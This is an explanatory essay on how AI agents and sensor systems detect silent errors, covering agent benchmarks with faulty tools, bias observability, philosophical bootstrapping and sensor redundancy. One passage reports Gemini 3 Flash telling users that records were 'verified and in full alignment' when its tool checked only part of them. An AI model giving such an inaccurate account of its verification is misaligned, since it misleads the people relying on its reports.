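Kraishan also tested whether a prompt could help agents notice wrong values. The prompt told both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. The instruction didn't help. The agents noticed 59.6% of wrong values with it and 60.6% without it.

Sun and colleagues' warning had worked much better than Kraishan's instruction. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction to check is less effective when the agent must also keep track of a plan. The two experiments also differed in other ways. Sun and colleagues' models could check the calculator by doing the sum themselves, whereas an agent that reads a wrong account balance can notice the error only if the figure conflicts with something earlier in the conversation. Sun and colleagues also told their models that the tool could be wrong,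 which was not part of Kraishan's instruction. Kraishan's standard prompt already included an instruction to keep working "if a tool behaves unexpectedly", so even the agents without the extra instruction had a hint that something might go wrong.

Long tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because a warning helped in another test with long tasks. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that mostly take 5 to 15 tool calls. In some runs a tool returns a wrong result only the first time the agent calls it, and in others every time. The researchers ran each model with a standard prompt and with one that warned it of possible failures. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

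| Model | No fault | Wrong once | Wrong once, with alert | Always wrong | Always wrong, with alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 6.8 | 43.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 17.0 |

When a tool was wrong only once, calling it again would have given the right result, but the agents seldom recovered without the alert. The alert also helped GPT-5.5, whose average across silent and explicit faults rose from 31.2% to 43.6%.

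The effect may be larger partly because some of these errors are easier to see. Zhu and colleagues' example of a silent failure is a negative stock count, which is impossible. Kraishan made numbers 20% to 60% too high or too low, which often leaves them plausible.

Yang and colleagues also found that prompting models to verify results made them adopt fewer wrong answers from all three tools and barely reduced accuracy when the tools were right. Labelling a search result as having low reliability helped every model they tested, but someone has to know the result is unreliable to label it.

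Together, the studies suggest that a warning works when the agent can see that a result is impossible or can find the answer another way. Kraishan's negative result comes from one instruction and one family of models, so it doesn't show that warnings are useless in long tasks.

### Checking a result again

Tao and Yin's benchmark, ToxicBench, usually gives the agent a way to find the right answer. Agents answer questions about small tables, most with 3 to 12 rows. A program alters a tool's result before the agent receives it but leaves the table intact, so an agent that rechecks the rows can discover the error.

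GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on 118 tasks fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when the agent could receive altered results, with the size of the drop depending on which of three software frameworks ran the agent. In 14% to 26% of these runs, the agent never received an altered result. If those runs were unaffected, the success rate fell by roughly 30 to 53 points in the remaining runs. In 27% to 53% of the runs with an altered result, the agent gave the wrong answer without questioning or checking it.

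Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more resistant. On a smaller set of numerical tasks, its average success fell from 99% to 78%, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 99% to 49%. The next table averages the results of these two models and Qwen3.6 by type of error. The success rates include all runs, while the last column includes only runs in which the agent received the error.

| Error in the tool's result | Success | Wrong answer given without a check |
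|---|---|---|
| Total or average multiplied by some factor | 50% | 62% |
| Wrong item at the top of a ranking | 58% | 37% |
| Right value with the wrong label | 59% | 55% |
| Treatment and control groups swapped | 59% | 50% |
| Outdated description of the data | 65% | 33% |
| Misleading search results | 69% | 22% |
| Meanings of two columns swapped | 96% | 0% |

Agents did better with outdated descriptions partly because they checked these in 67% of cases, compared with 21% for wrong labels. Tao and Yin designed the tasks to cover different types of error, so the table doesn't show how common each type is in real use.

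Tao and Yin then compared ways of checking, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In the simplest, the agent did the whole task again without seeing its first answer, and the system kept the second answer. This raised the success rate from 89% to 100%. When the agent was instead given its first answer and told to verify it, the success rate was 90%. Adding a general checklist of things to verify, such as units, labels and dates, gave 97%. All three methods took about twice as long as a single attempt.

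The plain retry did so well because the error occurred only once, so the second attempt could receive correct results. The ranking of the other methods is less certain, because the automatic scoring missed some correct answers. When people graded a sample of 20 tasks, verifying the first answer worked as well as the plain retry, although the automatic score for verification on those tasks was only 80%.

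A further experiment varied the instruction and the evidence separately. Agents made a second attempt at 24 questions about public datasets, after being told either simply to try again or to review their earlier work. The experiment ran each instruction twice per question. When the agents received correct data on the second attempt, trying again gave the right answer 48 times out of 48, and reviewing gave it 47 times. When they received the same wrong data as before, neither method gave a right answer.

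Tao and Yin also let the error recur, altering between 25% and 100% of the results that it could affect. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent checked its evidence and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had also returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but only one of those checks clearly contained the right answer. The agents may therefore have failed mainly because they lacked good evidence, not because they ignored it.

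All the checks in ToxicBench use the same tables, so they could not reveal an error in those tables. Asking a second model to check the work has a similar weakness if the two models tend to make the same errors.

### Are silent errors worse than error messages?

On the ToolMaze benchmark, wrong results returned without any warning reduced task completion more than error messages did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49% of tasks when a tool returned one error message and 5.8% when it returned one wrong result. Results from two other benchmarks suggest the opposite.

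*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with imperfect users and tools. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Faulty tools did more harm than ambiguous or contradictory users, especially when the fault came midway through a task. Among tool faults, outright failures to run did the most harm. The benchmark uses faults tuned to mislead a strong model while keeping the tasks solvable, so ordinary faults may do less harm.

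*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks such as handling customers' orders. Each tool call had up to a 40% chance of a fault, with a limit on the number of faults per task. Performance fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task type, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, completed 33.8% of tasks when the faults were factual errors, 28.9% when they were stale data and 12.4% when they were timeouts.

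The difference probably comes from what counts as success. In the order-handling tasks, an explicit error blocks an action such as changing an order, while a silent error lets it go through and alters only what the agent reads afterwards. A silent error is more dangerous when the task depends on the value the tool returns.

### Does more reasoning help?

The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. In Kraishan's experiment, they noticed faults less often than the ordinary versions of the same models, by 9.3 percentage points overall and by 16.6 points for Qwen3, the largest gap. The reasoning models changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, but recovered no more often. Wang and colleagues also found reasoning models less robust in most settings, and observed that these models tended to treat a faulty result as meaningful and build an elaborate explanation around it.

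In Yang and colleagues' tests, reasoning made two sizes of Qwen3 less likely to adopt plausible errors from all three tools tested. The larger model adopted wrong arithmetic 37.9% of the time without reasoning and 19.2% with it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, faulty tools reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 71% to 48% without reasoning, but only from 73% to 57% with it.

Part of the disagreement may come from Kraishan's method. If a reasoning model spots an error in its private reasoning and corrects for it without comment, he counts the error as missed.

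### Training with faulty tools

Developers usually train agents with tools that work. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead added faults to some practice tasks, including error messages, incomplete results and misleading information. They increased the number and difficulty of the faults whenever the agent did almost as well with them as without.

In a retail customer service test with faults, Qwen3-32B succeeded in 31.1% of attempts before training, 37.7% after ordinary training and 43.2% after training with faults. Without faults in the test, its success rates were 49.1%, 58.6% and 60.3% respectively, so training with faults did not reduce ordinary performance. The results also depended on the mix of practice tasks. When the researchers added faults to every practice task for the smaller Qwen3-8B, its success rate in a food-delivery test with faults fell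 from 21.5% to 13.3%, below the 16.0% it reached after training without faults.

The test was *AgentNoiseBench*, which several of the same researchers built around similar types of fault, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar ones. The training also introduced tool faults at random, so an agent could learn to be more careful in general but not which of a tool's answers to doubt.

### Tools that are wrong for one type of input

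The main experiments all have this limitation, as the table shows.

| Study | Some of the strongest models tested | When the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 | Once per task |
| Tao and Yin | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini | Once, or a set share of the time |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.6 | Throughout the task |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | On the first call, or on every call |
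| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At various stages of a task |
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues | GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.5 | At random |

None of them includes a tool that is always wrong for one type of input and right for the rest, like the catalogue in the first section that ignored a misnamed filter. Retrying a query does not expose such an error, and an agent that tries the tool on a few queries is likely to conclude that it is reliable, because it works well on most of them. A tool that is wrong on every call, such as Yang and colleagues' code tool, is easier to expose because the agent could test it with a sum that has a known answer.

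Dip and colleagues developed a program that re-checks suspicious results and then warns the agent. In one test, they altered ToolMaze so that the silent fault lasted for two calls instead of one. Other benchmarks leave out silent errors. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), for example, lists plausible wrong data and stale results among the faults to add in future.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes one case that comes closer. Gemini 3 Flash had to verify a set of wellness records that contained implausible locations, using a tool that did not check whether locations were plausible. The model reported that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment". The tool may have correctly checked what it was built to check, but the agent treated its approval as covering everything.

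Agents could in principle learn from experience where a tool fails. *RATED* (2026) presents a system that chooses tools for an agent from a large collection and ranks a tool lower after it fails. With faults in 30% of cases, the system chose a faulty tool 2.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for an existing method that doesn't adapt. But the system needs a signal that a tool has failed, which a silent error doesn't provide.

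Chen, Nguyen and colleagues gave agents a more detailed memory. It contains estimates of how often agents completed the task after each type of error from each tool, along with alternative tools and rules for when to retry. On new retail tasks, the memory raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 20.1% to 36.9% without retraining. Most of this gain came on tasks with explicit errors. On tasks with factual errors, success fell from 33.8% to 29.2%, although it rose to 39.8% when the researchers also trained the model on tasks with faults.

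This memory would not solve the problem of the misnamed filter, because it sorts its records by tool and type of error, not by type of query. It also learned from the benchmark's feedback on whether each task had succeeded, which an agent in ordinary use often does not get.

Even an agent that sorted its records by type of query would be slow to learn where a tool fails. Suppose a tool is always wrong for one type of query that makes up 5% of its calls, and the agent eventually learns the true answer to one query in ten. The agent will discover one of these errors about once in every 200 calls. Until it connects the errors with that type of query, its records will show only that the tool is right 95% of the time.

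## Can an agent detect an error in a channel it has no other way to check?

An agent cannot detect a constant bias from a channel's readings alone, because an accurate channel would produce the same readings if the true values were different. It may be able to detect the bias if it knows something more, such as how the true value changes over time. Some errors are visible in the raw signal, as when glare washes out a camera image, but an oxygen reading that is slightly too high usually looks the same as an accurate one.

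### Two explanations for the same readings

Suppose an oximeter's readings for one patient centre on 94%. The patient's saturation may be 94% and the oximeter accurate, or the saturation may be 92% and the oximeter 2 points too high. If the noise is the same in both cases, the reading equation gives

accurate oximeter: reading = 94 + 0 + noise

biased oximeter: reading = 92 + 2 + noise.

The two right-hand sides are equal, so every possible series of readings is equally likely under both explanations. For any true value x and any bias b, a channel with bias b that measures x produces the same readings as an unbiased channel that measures x + b.

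Any test that uses only the readings must therefore behave the same way in both cases. If it has a 30% chance of raising an alarm when the oximeter is biased, it also has a 30% chance when the oximeter is accurate. This is true of every possible calculation on the readings, so better software cannot help. More data doesn't help either, because both explanations predict every reading equally well. A Bayesian agent that starts out considering them equally likely will still do so after a million readings.

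The bias is not statistically identifiable, meaning the agent cannot work it out from the available data and assumptions. The agent can learn the sum of the true value x and the bias b to any precision, but it cannot separate the two.

### The same problem with groups

An agent that records the situation can compare average readings between groups, but the comparison runs into the same difficulty:

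gap in readings = gap in true values + gap in bias.

Suppose the readings average 95% in group G and 94% among everyone else, and the channel is accurate for everyone else. Each row of this table fits those figures.

| True average, group G | True average, others | Bias in group G |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94 | 0 |
| 94 | 94 | +1 |
| 93 | 94 | +2 |

In the last row, the group with less oxygen has the higher readings. Equal average readings would not rule out a bias either, since the bias could be hiding a real difference between the groups. An engineer who adjusts the readings until the two groups match is assuming that their true averages are equal, which is often false in a hospital.

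A language agent faces the same ambiguity when it searches a catalogue for samples that meet two conditions and gets a count of 240. The count may be right, or the service may have ignored one of the filters.

### The tracking example

A moving object gives an agent more to work with, because the laws of motion link each reading to the next. Suppose a robot travels in a straight line at constant velocity, and its only position sensor has a constant bias. The agent wants to know the starting position p, the velocity v and the bias c. Without noise, readings taken one second apart are

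y0 = p + c

y1 = p + v + c

y2 = p + 2v + c.

Engineers call a system observable if its readings, together with a known model of how it changes, determine all the unknowns. To test this, they put the coefficients of the unknowns into a table called the observability matrix.

| Reading | p | v | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| y0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

To solve for every unknown, the agent needs the rank of the matrix, which is the number of rows that carry new information, to equal the number of unknowns. Here the bottom row is twice the middle row minus the top row, so the rank is only 2, and there are three unknowns. Later readings don't help, because each one adds a row that is also a combination of the top two. The columns for p and c are identical, so the agent can learn v and the sum p + c but cannot separate p from c.

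If the readings are 105, 107 and 109 metres, the robot is moving at 2 metres per second. It may have started at 100 metres with a bias of +5, or at 105 metres with no bias. Either way, the next reading would be 111.

Adding an unbiased position sensor solves the problem. Its first reading is p, which adds the row (1, 0, 0) and raises the rank to 3. If it shows 100 metres, the bias of the original sensor must be +5. One such reading is enough as long as that bias stays constant, because the agent can subtract 5 from every reading from the original sensor. If the added sensor has an unknown bias of its own, there are four unknowns and the rank is still 3, so the agent learns the difference between the two biases but not the value of either.

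Whether an agent can detect a bias also depends on which sensor has it. *Riccati observers for position and velocity bias estimation* (2016) treats a vehicle whose velocity sensor has a constant bias, and notes that the bias is observable if the vehicle can measure its position directly. If the velocity reading is 0.5 metres per second too high, then after a minute the agent will expect the vehicle to be 30 metres further along than the position sensor shows. A different starting position could not explain this gap, because the gap keeps growing.

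Sometimes an agent can identify a bias only if it moves in certain ways. *Scalar-Measurement Attitude Estimation on SO(3) with Bias Compensation* (2026) describes a method for estimating an object's orientation. In one set-up, a steady rotation can be enough to estimate the orientation alone, but estimating a bias as well requires a rotation that keeps changing.

### What extra knowledge can reveal

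The negative result depends on the agent having no other information about the true value or the bias. Physical limits are one source of such information. Oxygen saturation cannot exceed 100%, so if readings averaged 101%, the bias would have to be at least +1. But when readings average 94%, the limit shows only that the oximeter isn't understating by more than 6 points. It doesn't rule out an overstatement, which is the more dangerous error. Software tools have logical limits as well. For example, a stock count cannot be below zero, so a negative count must be wrong.

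Knowing how the true value changes can help more. *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (2015) has software estimate a voltage sensor's unknown bias along with the battery's charge. The measured voltage equals the voltage that a known curve gives for that charge, minus losses inside the battery, plus the bias.

The shape of the curve determines whether the software can separate the charge from the bias. Suppose that over most of the range the voltage rises by 10 millivolts for each percentage point of charge. A sensor that reads 20 millivolts too high then makes the battery look 2 points too full. Draining the battery within that range doesn't expose the error, because the voltage falls at the same rate with or without the bias. But if the curve is steeper below 20% charge, the voltage starts to fall faster for the same current when the charge reaches 20%.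 The software can detect that change and compare the sensor's reading with the voltage that the curve gives for 20% charge. This works only if the curve is right. If aging has changed the battery's curve, the software may mistake that change for a sensor error.

An agent may also detect an error because it knows roughly what the true values should be. If a thermometer meant to report Fahrenheit averages 20 degrees over a month that normally averages 68, an error is far more likely than a record cold spell. Smaller errors are much harder to detect this way. Suppose that before the first reading, the agent expects the robot to be at 100 metres, with a standard deviation of 10, and expects the sensor to have no bias, with a standard deviation of 2. The sensor then reads 110. The best estimate attributes about 9.6 of the 10 unexpected metres to the robot's position and 0.4 to bias, in proportion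 to their variances of 100 and 4. The agent's uncertainty about the bias falls only from 2 metres to 1.96, and further readings cannot reduce it.

To detect a bias this way, the agent needs an estimate of the true values whose error is smaller than the bias. In EXAKT, dark skin raised readings by 0.6 to 1.5 points, so a hospital's software would need an estimate of average patient saturation accurate to within a few tenths of a point. It would also need evidence that the true average had not changed, since healthier patients and a biased oximeter would both raise the readings.

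### Errors with and without a trace

Most readings summarize a much richer signal. Two possible causes of the same reading may produce different raw signals, so an agent with access to the raw signal can sometimes detect an error.

| Error | Possible trace |
|---|---|
| Glare hides a car from a camera | Many pixels at their maximum value |
| A weak pulse disturbs an oximeter | Very small dips in the transmitted light |
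| A wind gauge jams at "no wind" | Readings that never vary, even in changeable weather |
| A price feed runs 15 minutes late | An old timestamp, if the feed includes one |
| Melanin raises an oxygen reading by a point | None in the reading, though less red light reaches the detector |
| A catalogue ignores a misnamed filter | None in the reply |

A trace usually shows that a reading is doubtful without giving the correct value. A weak pulse, for example, is a reason to distrust an oximeter, but it doesn't show whether the reading is too high or too low. The trace may also have a harmless cause, since a thicker finger dims the red light as melanin does.

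Someone also has to learn what a trace means. The machine-learning model described earlier could use low blood pressure to predict overstated oxygen readings only because it had learned from cases in which doctors also took a blood test. An agent that had only ever seen oximeter readings could notice a patient's weak pulse, but it couldn't discover that weak pulses tend to go with overstated readings.

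Software can miss an error even when there is a trace, as NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's degradation detection suggests.

### What detectors of unusual inputs can catch

Many AI systems include a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data. These detectors are best at catching errors that make the input look strange, such as glare filling a camera image. They often measure strangeness indirectly, by checking how uncertain a trained model is about the input or how far the model's internal representation of it is from those of familiar inputs.

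Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measure is the same as how unfamiliar an input is. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may be unsure about a blurred photograph of an ordinary dog but quite sure that a wolf is a dog, so a detector based on uncertainty would flag the dog and miss the wolf. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on examples of unusual inputs do not remove this mismatch. Methods that instead estimate how probable each input is also have limitations.

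Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss wrong readings that are common. For example, if an oximeter has measured thousands of dark-skinned patients and overstated oxygen in most of them, another overstated reading would be familiar.

A small shift within the normal range is especially hard to catch. Suppose readings across many patients follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a detector flags the highest 1% and the lowest 1%. If the channel starts adding 1.2 points to every reading, the total share flagged rises only from 2% to about 2.6%. The share flagged as high roughly doubles, while the share flagged as low drops from 1% to about 0.4%. If low readings are the dangerous ones, the detector now misses more than half of those it used to flag.

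A program that monitors averages would be better at detecting this change. The average of 1,000 such readings has a sampling error of about 0.13 points, so a jump of 1.2 points would stand out. But the program could not determine whether the oximeter or the patients had changed, and if the bias had been present from the first day, there would be no jump to detect.

Language agents can detect errors themselves, but Kraishan's agents missed many wrong values and sometimes objected to correct results. The errors he introduced were also far larger than an oximeter's error of a point or two.

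### A gauge that confirms itself

An agent may still be inclined to trust a channel because of its good record. Philosophers have long studied whether a source's own output can be evidence that the source is reliable, and their answers are relevant to how much trust such a record justifies.

Alston (1986) takes sense perception as his main example in *Epistemic Circularity*. The simplest way to support its reliability is to list many beliefs that people formed by looking or listening, and count how many were true. But somebody has to look to check a belief such as "there is a goldfinch outside the window." A photograph doesn't avoid this, because somebody has to look at it. The argument never uses "perception is reliable" as a premise, so it isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense. Yet anyone who accepts its premises is already relying on perception, which Alston calls epistemic circularity.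 He calls a source "basic" if every otherwise sound argument for its reliability has to draw on the source itself.

A hospital can check an oximeter's readings by ordering a blood test, but a program that receives only those readings has no independent way to check them.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published the best-known example in 2000. A driver named Roxanne has no information about whether her fuel gauge is reliable, but she believes whatever it shows. Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning roughly as follows:

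1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right on this occasion.
4. After many such days, the gauge has been right every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne's eyesight supports step 1, and the gauge alone supports step 2. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, step 4 collects the results, and step 5 generalises from them. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping. It is flawed because Roxanne would record a perfect score even if the gauge always overstated the fuel by a quarter of a tank. An AI agent would make the same mistake if it saved a tool's answers as facts and later graded the tool against them.

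Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge happens to be reliable, so step 2 is justified under the theory, which seems to provide no grounds for rejecting the steps that follow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects every theory on which a source can provide knowledge before anyone knows that the source is reliable. Cohen's later paper *Bootstrapping* adds that the problem arises in essentially the same form for theories that base justification on evidence.

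This reasoning doesn't have to generalise from many cases. Titelbaum points out that if Roxanne knew only that her gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could "prove" it reliable with a single reading.

An agent can make the same mistake more directly by trusting a source's own claim to be reliable. Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013) describes a visitor to an island where some people always answer correctly, some always answer incorrectly and some answer at random. The visitor asks a stranger whether he always answers correctly, and believes him when he says yes. An agent does something similar when it trusts a tool's answer because the tool also returned a success code.

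### Which step is wrong?

Barnett argues that someone who accepts steps 1 and 2 but rejects step 3 must hold that Roxanne can justifiably believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not that the two match. Someone who accepts step 4 but rejects step 5 must hold that she can justifiably believe that the gauge has a flawless record, yet have no reason to think it reliable. He finds both positions hard to defend.

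He therefore rejects step 2. On his view, Roxanne may not trust the gauge, even about the fuel, until she has some reason to think it reliable. This rule is sensible for a gauge, because she can look for the reason elsewhere. But if it applied to every source, she would need to check the gauge with her eyes and her eyes with something else, and eventually she would run out of sources. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory strict enough to block bootstrapping leads to scepticism, the view that people know almost nothing.

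Crispin Wright tries to stop this regress by arguing that people are entitled to trust a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence. Critics reply that this shows at most that people need to trust their senses, not that their senses are reliable. In any case, the entitlement would not extend to a fuel gauge or an oximeter.

### Replies that target the circularity

Alston is more tolerant of circular arguments. If someone can be justified in believing what she sees without first establishing that her eyesight is reliable, then its good record can justify her in believing that it is reliable. He accepts that this argument cannot persuade anyone who truly doubts her eyesight, because she would also doubt the premises. In a 1993 book that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he adds that a crystal-ball gazer could likewise say that if the ball is reliable, its record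 will show that it is. His reply therefore doesn't help an agent that needs to distinguish a good channel from a bad one. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that his position has worse consequences than even he thought.

Titelbaum objects that Roxanne's investigation cannot fail. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if it meets these conditions:

- The person doesn't yet have justification for a claim.
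- She knows in advance that the investigation will give her no reason to reject it.
- She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

In his illustration, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so it would be absurd if listening justified him in believing them, even if they happen to be true.

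A theory has to give something up to rule out no-lose investigations. Titelbaum shows that it could rule them out by adopting the principle that a person who lacks justification for a belief can always tell that she lacks it. But a reliabilist cannot accept that principle, because someone with a broken fuel gauge may have no way of knowing that her beliefs about the fuel level lack justification. An agent that receives a silent error is in the same position as the person with the broken gauge.

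Jonathan Weisberg attributes the error in bootstrapping to "epistemic feedback." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, this occurs when a person infers some intermediate claims from her evidence, and those claims then make a final conclusion more probable than the original evidence did. Suppose a gauge with four possible readings is either always right or shows a level at random, Roxanne gives each possibility a 50% chance, and the pattern of readings gives no clue about which is true. After ten readings, the chance that the gauge is reliable is still 50%. If she had also looked into the tank each time and found a match, the odds that it is reliable would be 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. When Roxanne bootstraps, she treats the levels she inferred from the gauge as if she had seen them in the tank.

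Banning feedback would keep Roxanne from becoming overconfident, but it would leave her at 50%, with no way to find out more. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, also consider a complete ban excessive and argue that milder restrictions are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups their proposal with the idea that an investigation must be able to count against the claim it tests.

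The battery example meets that standard even though it uses the voltage sensor's own readings. If the sensor has no bias, its readings should start to fall faster at the voltage given by the curve. If the faster fall starts at a different voltage, the software has evidence of an error. In Titelbaum's version of the fuel gauge example, Roxanne's brother may drive the car or add fuel each day, so the readings follow no pattern. Without the brother, she could check the gauge in a similar way, because a gauge that rises during a long drive is obviously wrong.

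### Random errors are easier to catch

Another reply draws on Robert Nozick and Fred Dretske, who held that a person knows something only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false. By that standard, Roxanne doesn't know that her gauge is reliable, because her method would have convinced her of that even if the gauge had been unreliable.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a complication that Alvin Goldman raised. People would notice if their eyesight were unreliable at random, because it would give them a mass of contradictory beliefs, but they might never notice if it were systematically wrong. Noise and bias differ in the same way. An agent can estimate the noise in a channel by repeatedly measuring something constant and seeing how much the readings vary, but that check does not reveal a constant bias. The standard is controversial, partly because it seems to rule out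 some ordinary knowledge gained by generalising from experience.

The same encyclopedia also discusses people who already have reason to doubt a source. They cannot remove the doubt by consulting the source again. Once a program has learned that its oximeter may overstate blood oxygen in dark-skinned patients, a long run of normal readings from those patients is no reason to dismiss that possibility.

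### What would break the tie

To tell whether a patient is at 94% with an accurate oximeter or at 92% with a biased one, an agent needs evidence that would differ between the two cases. The most direct evidence is a reference measurement, such as an arterial blood test, which would show about 94% in the first case and about 92% in the second.

An action can also distinguish the two cases, but only if the agent knows what the true value will be afterwards. Giving the patient enough oxygen to raise saturation by 3 points would move the readings to 97% in both cases. Driving the robot forward 3 metres fails for the same reason, but parking it at a dock whose position the agent knows would reveal the bias. A known change can still reveal a sensor that responds too weakly, as the oximeter did on the pigs with pigmented skin.

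Outcomes that depend on the true value also provide evidence, but often late. Roxanne will learn that her gauge overstates the fuel if the car runs out while the gauge still reads a quarter full. A patient's outcome is weaker evidence about an oximeter, because patients deteriorate for many reasons. If a complication occurred in 7% of patients when the oximeter was accurate and in 14% when it was biased, an agent would need to follow roughly 100 patients to tell with reasonable confidence whether the oximeter was biased.

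Finally, the agent can consult a second channel. Roxanne could lower a dipstick into the tank, and if it showed three-quarters when the gauge read "full", at least one of them would be wrong. Titelbaum notes that philosophers recommend such independent checks but rarely explain what makes a check independent. If somebody had marked the levels on the dipstick by reading them off the gauge, the two would agree even if both were wrong.

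## What can be learned by comparing several channels?

Comparing two channels that measure the same thing can show that one of them is wrong, and comparing three can usually show which one. Both results depend on the channels not making the same mistake at the same time. If ice, fog or shared training data causes the same error in most of them, the comparison may detect no fault, or may flag the one correct channel as faulty.

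### Two sensors and three

Airliners measure their angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, with small vanes on the fuselage. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The Boeing 737 MAX has two of these vanes. Its MCAS software automatically pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too large, but originally used only one vane at a time.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the gap was more than 59 degrees. *Boeing 737 MAX*, a critical paper on a US Senate committee's website, quotes these figures from the official investigations. In both cases the plane's automated flight-control software, MCAS, acted on the high reading, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

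Comparing the two sensors would have exposed both faults. Boeing's safety analysis had rated unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" rather than "hazardous", and that rating did not require a second sensor. After the crashes, Boeing proposed that MCAS use both. Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and redundancy* (2019), by the former Boeing avionics engineer Peter Lemme, explains that a system with two sensors can switch a function off when they disagree, which is safer than acting on bad data. To keep the function running after a fault, the system needs a third sensor to show which reading is wrong.

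A simple way to combine readings that disagree is to take the middle one. If three sensors show 4.1, 4.3 and 25 degrees, the middle reading is 4.3, while the average is 11.1. With only the 4.1 and 25 readings, a program cannot determine from the numbers alone which is right.

The Lion Air sensor is also an example of a poor second channel. Each sensor contains two devices that separately measure how far the vane has turned. Investigators found that a repair shop could give both devices the same bias by leaving a test instrument in the wrong mode, and comparing the two would not reveal the error. *Boeing 737 MAX* objects that the investigators showed only that this mistake was possible, and that the aircraft had flight-control faults before mechanics fitted the sensor.

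### Four, five and six satellites

A satellite navigation receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing the satellite's signal. The receiver's own clock is slightly off, which adds the same error to every distance. That makes four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock error), so the receiver needs four satellites. With exactly four, it has no spare measurement to check the answer against, and wrong data from one satellite shifts the calculated position.

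With a fifth satellite, the receiver can use four satellites to predict the distance to the fifth and compare the prediction with the measured distance. If the two differ by much more than the noise, at least one of the five measurements is faulty. But any four are consistent with each other, so the receiver can't identify the faulty one from this comparison.

With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each one in turn and check whether the other five agree. If only one satellite is faulty and the satellites are well spread across the sky, the five will agree only when the faulty one is left out. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. The same counting applies to other channels. A room's temperature is a single unknown, so one thermometer is enough to measure it, two can detect a fault, and three can identify the faulty thermometer.

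The check can't detect some combinations of errors. If every distance is 300 metres too long, the receiver treats the excess as an error in its clock and still finds the right position. If the errors happen to make the measured distances match those from a point a kilometre away, the measurements are consistent with each other but give the wrong position.

### Residual tests

A residual is the gap between a reading and the value predicted from other information, and RAIM is one kind of residual test. The other information doesn't have to come from the same kind of sensor. For example, an aircraft's angle of attack is roughly known while it accelerates along the runway, so a 21-degree error should stand out. Lemme argues that such a test would have caught the Lion Air sensor's error before take-off. The Ethiopian sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, which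 he thinks software should also have recognised as a fault. He considers tests like these more useful than a third sensor.

Noise limits how small an error a residual test can catch. Suppose a satellite receiver's residual has a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the receiver raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 40 metres in either direction. It will raise a false alarm about once in 16,000 checks. A fault that shifts the residual by 60 metres will set off the alarm in 98% of checks, but one that shifts it by 20 metres will do so in only 2%.

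Averaging many comparisons can reveal smaller errors, but only the part of each error that the channels don't share. In EXAKT, the British oximeter study, dark skin raised readings by 0.6 points on one model and 1.5 on another. If a hospital put both models on the same patients, the average gap between their readings would differ by 0.9 points between patients with light and dark skin. The comparison would not reveal the 0.6 points that both models add for dark skin.

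### The effect of a common cause

An error that affects several channels at once because they share a weakness is a common-cause error. Suppose three channels answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong 5% of the time, and the system follows the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% of cases.

Now suppose that in 3% of cases a shared cause, such as ice, makes all three wrong. Each channel is still wrong 5% of the time in total if it also errs independently in about 2.1% of the remaining cases. The majority is then wrong in

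0.03 + 0.97 × (3 × 0.021² × 0.979 + 0.021³) = 3.1% of cases.

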